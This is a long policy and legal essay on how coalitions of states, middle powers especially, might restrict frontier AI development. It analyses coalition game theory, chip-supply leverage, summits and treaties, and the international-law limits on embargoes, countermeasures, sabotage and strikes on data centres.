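A state is better off joining only once seven others have joined, because seven penalties of 0.6 add up to 4.2, which is more than the 4 it saves by staying out. The remaining three states then have good reason to join. Until then, each new member loses by joining. The first would lose 4, and four founders would each end up 1 worse off than if none had joined. Even a coalition of seven might not hold together, since a member that left would face penalties from only the other six, a total of 3.6.

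The example also assumes that members lose nothing by punishing an outsider. If each member lost 0.2 for every outsider it punished, a state would gain from joining only once the coalition had eight members.

A treaty can reduce the risk to founders by taking effect only when enough states have signed. If the ten states set that number at eight, early signers would lose nothing while they waited, and once the treaty was in force none of the eight would gain by leaving. The middle-power draft has such a condition, with thresholds of 20% of world GDP and population. Stronger penalties would also help. If each member could impose a penalty of 1.5 on an outsider, states would be better off joining once three were in, so much depends on whether a few states control something the others cannot do without.

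The economist William Nordhaus studied the same problem for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model of the world economy, stable coalitions cut emissions only minimally unless their members penalised outsiders. A small tariff on everything outsiders exported to the club was enough to bring most regions in, although a club that wanted deeper cuts needed a higher tariff. A tariff raises money for the members who impose it, but members who refuse to sell chips lose customers, so a chip club would be harder to hold together than Nordhaus's climate club.

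Scott Barrett, another economist, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found that a treaty with no outside enforcer can attract many members mainly when it achieves little more than they would achieve alone. When cooperation would do the most good, states are usually too tempted to leave. The ten-state example is similar. If a state gave up 0.9 to adopt a measure and got back 1, it would adopt the measure without any treaty. Reporting AI incidents may be about that small a burden, but halting large training runs would be a far greater one.

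### When one outsider can ruin the result

The example so far assumes that each state's restraint does some good whatever the others do. Now suppose that one outsider's dangerous project destroys the benefit for everybody. If all ten states restrain themselves, each still ends up with 5. If nine restrain themselves and one carries on, each of the nine loses 5 and gains nothing.

A state would no longer be tempted to leave a full agreement, because its payoff would drop from 5 to 0 even if nobody punished it. In theory this is a much easier problem, because a government that understands the danger wants to take part as long as everyone else does.

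The difficulty is that each state has to trust all the others. A state that restrains itself now gains 10 if all the others do the same and nothing otherwise, and it gives up 5 either way, so it should restrain itself only if it thinks a full agreement is more likely than not. If it judges the other nine separately, it has to be about 93% sure of each one (0.93⁹ is just over 0.5). At 90% each, the chance that all nine comply is only 39%, and a cautious government would stay out. Penalties of 0.6 from each member hardly help, because with eight members in, a ninth state would lose 5 by joining and 4.8 by staying out. Inspectors would help more than sanctions here, because they can raise each state's confidence that the others will comply.

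Paying the holdout to join may also work. When the tenth state joins, the other nine each go from −5 to 5, a total gain of 90, so they could cover the newcomer's cost of 5. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) uses smallpox as an example. One country with the disease could reinfect all the others, so richer countries had good reason to help pay for vaccination in poorer ones.

This reasoning assumes that the holdout believes in the danger. A government that does not will consider only the 5 it would save by carrying on. Penalties from nine members, worth 5.4, would barely outweigh that, and penalties from eight would not. If the government thinks the project will bring it lasting military superiority, carrying on is worth far more than 5 to it, and no plausible payment or penalty will be enough.

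The first version fits AI if each project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the second fits if the chance is 90%. So the people most frightened of superintelligence need nearly every government to join the agreement, including governments that do not share their fear.

### Who controls the hardware

Real states are far from equal. American, Taiwanese, Dutch and Korean firms dominate the chip supply chain and make products that AI developers cannot easily replace, so the firms' governments could in principle impose penalties much larger than 0.6.

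Hardly any of them could do it alone, though. ASML assembles its most advanced chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, but makes their light sources in San Diego and buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese firms dominate the market for the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers spread on silicon wafers. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Micron had roughly a fifth of that market in 2025, so if South Korea cut off American developers, they would still have a domestic supplier, but it couldn't provide nearly enough memory.

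These products also differ in how fast a ban would hurt. Losing Korean memory would hurt developers within months, because every new AI processor needs it. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC and other chipmakers would keep using the ones they have, and the shortage would build up over years. A coalition that expects superintelligence within a year or two would gain little from stopping ASML's shipments.

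Most compute is in the two countries that a middle-power coalition would be trying to influence. *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in early 2026, puts the combined share of the United States and China at around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%, based on a sample that covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the total. The exact shares are uncertain, but if middle powers limited training only on their own territory, they would leave about nine-tenths of the capacity unrestricted.

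### What export controls on China have achieved

The best evidence on chip sanctions comes from the American controls on China. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023, and the Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019.

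The controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, and they partly explain China's small share of world capacity. Chinese chipmakers still cannot buy the machines that their Taiwanese rivals use. But the controls have not kept China far from the frontier. The Chinese firm SMIC was making fairly advanced phone processors on older machines by 2023, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month lag suggests that years of restrictions produced a modest lead. Smuggling has also helped China keep up. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners were still promising to work together against it, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

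The sanctioning side has also wavered. In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip the US had previously withheld. Franklin (2026), an essay on opportunities for middle powers, says the administration wanted to preserve Nvidia's market dominance and calm a dispute in which China had restricted exports of rare-earth metals. A coalition would face both pressures too. Its chip companies would lobby over lost sales, and the country it targeted would look for something to withhold in return.

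This is an even bigger problem for smaller countries. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and within about two months the Dutch government had suspended the order it used to take control. It had acted and faced retaliation alone, which the middle-power draft tries to prevent by having all members take each step together.

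The chip controls on China are fair evidence of how much sanctions can slow a rival, but we can't infer much from them about whether China would accept limits on AI to have them lifted. A penalty encourages a state to join a coalition only if joining ends the penalty, and Washington has never offered China free access to chips in return for accepting safety rules. Franklin notes that the H200 sales came with limits on military and intelligence use but no conditions on AI safety.

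### What middle powers and the United States could withhold from each other

A middle-power coalition would have leverage over China, which needs foreign chip equipment. But most frontier developers are American, so the coalition would have to put pressure on an ally. If South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands jointly refused to sell the United States memory, chemicals and machines, the American industry would suffer badly. Taiwan could do still more damage by withholding finished processors.

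These governments seem very unlikely to do so. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025. American troops help defend South Korea and Japan, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. The United States could also retaliate within the same supply chain, since it makes ASML's light sources and most chip-design software.

The middle powers could more plausibly restrict access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members admit only AI products whose developers accept testing before deployment and independent audits. Franklin similarly favours mandatory rules on transparency and incident reporting for any developer that operates in these countries, so that companies comply whatever position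 the US or China takes.

Letting AI companies sell in member states only if they follow the coalition's rules would cost members less than an embargo, because many companies would comply and go on selling. American developers have spent heavily on data centres and need customers abroad to pay for them. The EU's AI Act is a precedent, though a discouraging one. Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy EU rules, has yet to appear in AI, and that many governments have instead turned to softer rules or to deals with the United States or China. It adds that France and Germany, worried about their own competitiveness, lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. But most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, so the European market does give the EU some influence.

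A company can also stay out of a coalition's market and wait. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones for months in 2024 and 2025, and blamed EU competition law. If a coalition shut out the best models, or their developers withheld them, the coalition's businesses would fall behind and its cyber defences might weaken. Voters would notice those losses well before any gain in safety.

The United States could do much more harm in the short run. American companies took about 70% of European spending on cloud computing in 2025, and public services run on their systems. Washington could restrict chips and access to frontier models, impose tariffs or cast doubt on its military guarantees. The European Council on Foreign Relations says the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies.

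Some writers think middle powers could respond by threatening to change suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that a bloc of countries could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or to European-designed chips if the United States cut them off. This threat might get them better terms of access, but it looks self-defeating as a way to make AI safer, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous.

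Franklin argues that the transatlantic quarrel over Greenland has given European governments more freedom, since China no longer has to see them as an extension of American policy. They might then persuade China to accept some safety measures, which would weaken the American argument that restraint means losing the AI race. He admits that this is very optimistic. The quarrel has reduced Europe's trust in the United States much more than its dependence on it.

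Most of these governments care more about getting access to AI than about setting rules for it. Chatham House reports that middle powers have become less willing to support strict governance because they fear being shut out, and that many poorer countries put infrastructure and computing power first. The European Council on Foreign Relations also recommends a "club" of middle powers, but its members would pool money to develop their own AI. In the terms of the example, many potential members think they would lose well over 5 by accepting restraint.

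### The American-led supply-chain group

The states with the most leverage over hardware have begun to organise, but under American leadership and for another purpose. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. In November 2026 those six states, along with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains.

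VOA reports that the ten governments promised to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to cooperate to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. The document is a declaration, not a treaty, and the published wording that VOA quotes does not limit how the members develop AI. The US State Department said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any country, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field.

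Chatham House sees Pax Silica as a coalition based on what each member can supply rather than on shared values, and cites the researcher Anton Leicht's view that such groups may eventually prove stronger. If a future American president wanted to enforce safety rules through chip exports, much of the necessary coalition would already exist, although neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed in San Francisco. For now, the group makes a middle-power embargo on the United States less likely, because Japan and South Korea have promised to protect the supply chain it would disrupt.

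### Summits, institutes and a treaty on human rights

Governments have been meeting about AI safety since November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety 'Bletchley Declaration'* (2023) reports that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised shared risks from frontier AI and encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and reduced those risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on a plan to test models before and after release. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* describes the plan as a move away from letting companies alone decide whether their models are safe, but neither the plan nor the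 declaration was legally binding.

The later summits had more participants and focused less on danger. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* points out that the organisers dropped "safety" from the title in Seoul in 2024, then chose "action" as the theme in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. The New Delhi meeting of February 2026 ended with another non-binding declaration and voluntary commitments from companies to study AI's effects. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. The summits have kept governments talking, but a state gives up nothing by attending and faces no penalty for staying away, so the summits work much like the example before anyone adds penalties.

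The national safety institutes that grew out of these meetings do more practical work. Scholefield and colleagues report that by early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had institutes or similar bodies. Those seven had formed an international network with Australia, Kenya and South Korea in November 2024. China is not a member. The network's members compare testing methods and have tried them together on the same models. They have no treaty, and membership doesn't give an institute the right to see a company's model. In December 2025 they took "safety" out of the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

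The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by WSOC-TV. That gap could become a source of influence for Britain. Few countries can test a frontier model themselves, so a coalition could offer its members access to British expertise, which costs little to share. So far Britain has offered it without asking for anything in return.

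Of the existing groupings of states, only the one formed around the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has binding rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the convention in May 2024. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-members, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States have signed the convention, but it binds only states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

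Ratification has been slow. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, Newsbeast reports, but the EU's governments had yet to make the final decision. North Macedonia signed only in May 2026 and still had to study what changes its laws would need.

The convention would do little about frontier AI even if every signatory ratified it. Its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, mainly when public authorities or companies working for them use AI. It leaves out national defence, lets states exempt national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems not yet in use, so it would not limit training runs. Barrett's result helps explain why such a broad group signed, since most signatories already had laws covering much of what the convention requires.

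### The call for control of September 2026

The closest thing to a middle-power coalition on frontier AI began on 21 September 2026, when Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed it. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

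The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory tests before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems pass certain levels of ability. These requests are not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency, both of which governments would still have to negotiate.

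The organisers did not intend to shut out the superpowers. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek account that draws on Politico, reports that Stubb hopes the United States and China will eventually join and that he personally favours a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Støre wants the G7 and G20 to push the talks forward because they are smaller and more focused. The organisers also chose not to ask for any slowdown or pause. That probably brought in more signatures, but the group has not yet tried to agree on measures that would require sacrifices from its members.

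By rough 2024 figures, the twenty countries have about 15% of world GDP and 6% of world population. If the Commission's signature counted for the whole EU, the shares would be about 25% and 10%. The group would then meet the economic condition in the middle-power draft but have only half the population the draft requires. Adding India would satisfy both conditions. PYMNTS reports that more than thirty leaders had endorsed the call by late October, so support is still growing.

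The absence of Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India matters more than the number of states that signed. Of the states with much control over the hardware, only the Netherlands and Germany signed. Only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this call and the San Francisco Declaration two months later. So the states most willing to ask for control of frontier AI mostly could not enforce it.

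Some of the signatories have begun to follow up. Norway will put the safety of frontier AI first when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern the technology. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* says that on 12 November the two countries agreed to explore closer work between their national AI bodies on testing and security, and between their diplomatic initiatives. This brings Britain closer to the group, though an agreement to explore closer work is a weak commitment.

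### Britain's plan for the G20

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the British presidency. The G20's members are nineteen large countries, the EU and the African Union. They include the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, so the talks would include every government that hosts a leading developer and most of those that control the hardware.

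10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that Burnham proposed. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

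The institute had written to Burnham the day before he spoke. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute described evidence that AI is already speeding up the development of new models, and called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go. A recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry gave the warning more force. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them.

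The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are political promises. The United States could hold up the compact or refuse to join it, and Trump has publicly dismissed the need for international guardrails. The other members could go ahead without the United States, as they did at the Johannesburg summit in 2025. The United States stayed away and declined to join the summit's declaration, which covered AI, but the other leaders adopted it anyway, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. A compact without the United States would lack the government with authority over most of the frontier companies, but it might still commit the large markets that LaForge and Orr want to use as leverage.

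Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain, too, has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home. Waiting is tempting because the first country to restrain its own developers bears the disadvantage alone, but it also gives other governments a reason to doubt Britain as a leader. Ministers said in October that they were considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. Passing it before the summit would burden Britain little and would show that at least one of the four guardrails can work as law.

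The Manchester summit is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). By then about fourteen months of Amodei's "year or two" will have passed, and the leaders would be agreeing on principles and would still have to negotiate any binding rules. The draft standards could be useful much sooner. If the EU, India, Japan and a few others each required developers to meet the standards before selling there, they would have a common test and a penalty for failing it without waiting for everyone in Manchester to agree.

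## What a coalition may lawfully do without the Council

Members of a coalition can keep untested AI out of their own markets, as they do unsafe cars. If an outsider keeps building dangerous systems, they may also want to cut off its chips, freeze its assets, hack its data centres or even bomb them. Each of these steps needs a stronger legal justification than the one before. Without the Council's authorization, the coalition would lack sufficient justification for bombing and for some of the lesser steps.

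### What a treaty can do to outsiders

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If India stayed out of a coalition, it would not breach the coalition's treaty by training a model above the treaty's limit.

Under Article 38 of the Convention, a treaty rule can still bind states that haven't joined the treaty once it has become customary law. That requires wide and consistent practice, and a state that objects from the start can usually claim an exemption. The United States has already objected in the Security Council to international control of AI.

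A coalition can also press a state outside it to sign its treaty. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter. During the negotiations in the late 1960s, many developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A signature obtained through a chip embargo would therefore probably be valid, while one obtained by threatening to bomb a data centre would not.

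### Refusing to trade

International law allows states to act in unfriendly ways toward one another. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the general ban on intervening in another state's affairs, although it did breach a friendship treaty between the two countries. A coalition that stopped selling chips to another state would mainly risk breaching its trade agreements.

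World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans and discrimination between members, and an embargo on outsiders would involve both. The coalition would rely on the security exception in Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods. This lets a state take action "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as when the trade supplies a military or during an "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. It took the term to cover armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state. Worry about a new technology would probably not qualify, but a standoff over a superintelligence project might.

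The coalition could also use the exception for measures that protect human life. It would then have to show that milder measures would not work and that it treated similar countries alike. A ban on selling chips to any country without adequate safeguards would be easier to defend than a ban on selling to non-members, because it would be based on the danger.

The practical risk is small in any case. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has not had to lift them. The WTO's appeal body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

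### Countermeasures and the duty to prevent harm

Stronger pressure may break international law. If members froze the reserves that an outsider's central bank kept with them, they could defend this as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop its own breach. They would have to ask the outsider to stop before acting, keep the response proportionate and end it once the outsider complied. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) notes that countermeasures may not involve force. They should also be reversible where possible, so destroying chips would be hard to justify.

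The coalition would have to name the duty the outsider had broken, and it could not cite its own treaty. International law has no general ban on building dangerous technology. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found no rule limiting a state's armaments apart from rules the state had accepted. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds "glaring inadequacies" in how the law regulates peacetime military preparations, particularly those involving disruptive technologies.

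The best candidate is the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada liable for smelter fumes that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because a state must not knowingly let its territory be a source of such harm to others. The duty requires only reasonable care, so a government does not breach it just because a company on its territory hurts someone abroad.

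After the Medicare intrusion, for example, Australia would have had to show that the US government should have foreseen the danger and did too little about it. That would have been difficult in June 2026 and somewhat easier a month later, after the Hugging Face attack made the danger public. The standard of reasonable care also depends on what other governments do. If thirty states licensed large training runs and tested the resulting models, a state that did neither would look negligent. A coalition could therefore raise the standard even for states that never joined.

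The duty is harder to apply to a superintelligence project, because the coalition wants to act before any harm occurs. But in 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river without first assessing the risk to Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. By analogy, a government that let a company start a very risky training run without any safety assessment might already be in breach. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on cross-border harm that expressly cover a low probability of disaster. But they are not binding, and they concern harm with physical causes, so they fit an engineered virus better than a cyberattack.

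If the outsider did assess its project and judged it safe, the two sides would argue about probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% would call the assessment reckless, but a judge would have trouble choosing between the two sides' experts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse ignoring a grave danger. It argues that states already have an international duty to regulate AI and to cooperate against the threat, and that people could test this claim in human rights courts. Until a court accepts the argument, it is a weak basis for freezing another country's assets.

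Lawyers also disagree about who may respond to a breach. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, although Russia had attacked Ukraine and not them. Many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure, but others think only the injured state may take one. The same objection applies to the middle-power draft, because its members would impose every penalty together. Their best answer is that a superintelligence project endangers each of them, so each is an injured state.

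A state that cannot prove a breach might instead plead necessity. This excuses an unlawful act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", as long as the act does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The ICJ said in 1997 that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. A 2% chance of catastrophe does not come close to that standard, though a 90% chance does. The plea might excuse hacking a training run to stop it without damaging anything, but it cannot excuse aggression. A state that helped create the danger cannot use the plea, which could be a problem for the United States and China because their companies lead AI development.

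### When a state may use force in self-defence

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. Apart from Council authorisation, the main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate.

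Lawyers have long argued about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defense. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic describes three positions, according to Middle East Eye. The strictest allows force only after an attack has occurred, while a looser one also allows it when an attack is imminent. The loosest also allows it against threats further in the future, particularly threats to a state's existence. Milanovic says most international lawyers consider this last position untenable.

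The idea of imminence dates from 1837, when British forces from Canada burned an American steamer, the *Caroline*, that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Middle East Eye summarises the modern test as clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a narrow window in which to stop it.

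Some governments stretch this test by asking when the last chance to prevent an attack will come. That version fits superintelligence best because, if nobody could stop such a system once it existed, the last chance would come during training, perhaps months before the system did any harm.

Self-defence is a response to an attack, and a developer that loses control of its system has not attacked anyone. In 2003 the ICJ rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran partly because it was not satisfied that Iran had specifically targeted American ships. The case for self-defence under Article 51 would be stronger against a government that planned to use superintelligence to subdue its rivals. Even then, the coalition would need evidence that the government had decided to attack, not just that it would soon be able to. The coalition would bear the burden of proof, and a lawyer in the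 International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* makes the same point about those strikes. Much of the evidence would probably be intelligence that members did not want to publish.

### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun to operate. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs. Twelve days later the Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

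The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the nearest precedent for bombing a data centre before it causes harm, and it weakens the coalition's case. Iraq had accepted international inspections at Osirak, which made the attack harder to defend. A coalition would get more sympathy if it struck a project whose government had turned inspectors away, but refusing an inspection is not an armed attack either. After the strike, Iraq moved its weapons work to secret sites and expanded it, and inspectors discovered the full scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI developer could respond similarly by spreading its chips over smaller sites.

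Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and other targets on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. Israel told the Council that it faced an "existential and imminent threat", according to Just Security. Most lawyers who commented were unconvinced. Milanovic called the attack "almost certainly illegal", and Völkerrechtsblog published a petition against the strikes signed by international law scholars. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the American strikes were also illegal, because Iran had not attacked the United States and Israel had no valid claim of self-defence for the United States to support. Just Security reports that France, Germany and the United States nevertheless reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

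The gap between lawyers and governments widened in February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The strikes of the first twelve hours, almost nine hundred by Khachatryan's count, killed Iran's Supreme Leader. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) finds a broad consensus among lawyers that the operation was illegal. Shany and Cohen had defended the June 2025 attack as part of a wider war in which groups backed by Iran were already attacking Israel, but they thought that argument was now much harder to make. Canada and Australia nevertheless supported the new operation within hours, and Germany's chancellor said that this was no time to lecture allies.

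In March 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that Iran stop attacking seven other countries in the region but did not mention the strikes that had started the war. The United States had let the Council condemn an ally in 1981, but this time it had taken part in the strikes itself and could veto any resolution condemning them.

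The law has therefore changed less than the consequences of breaking it. A superpower that bombed a data centre could expect plenty of legal criticism but little punishment, while Canada or Japan could not count on the same leniency.

Shany and Cohen suggest that some governments are returning to an older doctrine of self-preservation, under which the law cannot stop a state from protecting its own existence. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would find this doctrine attractive. They could cite the ICJ's 1996 opinion, which did not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. But Shany and Cohen consider the doctrine "highly problematic" because any government could abuse it. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to their article, calls the February strikes a clear violation of Article 2(4).

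As well as citing prevention, the US State Department argued through its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, that the strikes were part of an armed conflict with Iran that had begun before February, according to Open Legal Blog Archive (2026). A coalition could not make that argument about a country with which it was at peace.

### The self-defence clauses in AI agreements

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, which covers sabotage and bombing, cites Article 51 of the Charter and applies even to states that never joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues would require the attacker to publicly identify its target and say what would make it stop, to avoid seizing territory or trying to change the regime, and to stop once the coalition has verified that the threat is gone. These conditions would help show that the force was necessary and proportionate, but they do not make up for the lack of an armed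 attack, which Article 51 requires.

The clause has some legal value against members, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its territory and members would have done so in advance. Many lawyers think, however, that members could withdraw that consent before any military action began.

A treaty clause authorizing force has almost no legal value against outsiders. An outsider never agreed to it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter duties would override it. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention also voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, and most lawyers think the ban on aggression is one. The middle-power draft has the same problem when it treats extremely dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack. Its members can promise not to object to one another's strikes, but they cannot waive an outsider's right not to be attacked.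 If most of the world endorsed this broader definition of armed attack, courts might eventually read Article 51 of the Charter differently, but endorsement by states with a fifth of the world's people and income would not be enough.

Scher and colleagues cite earlier cases, including the June 2025 strikes and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010 and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. These cases are good evidence that powerful states sometimes act this way, but they do little to show that other states accept it as lawful.

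### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects with or without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. States will therefore disable any project that gets too close to superintelligence, they argue, and the threat of sabotage will deter states from going that far. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it is already the default because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers or insiders could still damage it.

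They describe a ladder of escalation. Against an outsider, and without the Council, its steps would probably have the following legal status:

| Step | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages | No general treaty forbids it, though it breaks the target's own law |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading a training run | Many governments would call it a breach of sovereignty; needs a prior breach or a plea of necessity |
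| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | A use of force if it causes serious physical damage |
| Military strike | Bombing a data centre | A use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack on the target |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | War, with even less claim to be necessary or proportionate |

This kind of deterrence does not require any country to sign an agreement, but it might lead to one, since a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors see that its project is harmless. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat of sabotage alone might be enough to make countries police themselves.

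But deterrence works only if each side knows what the other will attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas nobody may be able to tell when a project is close to superintelligence. A nervous government might attack an ordinary training run or miss a dangerous one. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning, because if the failure looks like bad luck, the developer will try again.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that rivals make the escalation ladder, and their readiness to use it, common knowledge. That would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but the Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. The ICJ held in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that promised to bomb any superintelligence project might therefore break the law even if it never attacked. In practice this would hardly restrain the nuclear powers, which have relied on threats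 of doubtful legality for decades.

### War with a nuclear-armed outsider

An unlawful strike on a data centre would probably give the target a legal right to strike back, and its allies could help. Suppose the strike has an even chance of ending a project that would otherwise have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. It removes one percentage point of risk, so it does more harm than good if it adds more than a 1% chance of an equally terrible war. If the project has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the strike removes 45 points, and coalition members might accept a serious risk of nuclear war. The target's government presumably puts the risk closer to 2%, or it would not have started the project, so it would see the strike as an unprovoked attack.

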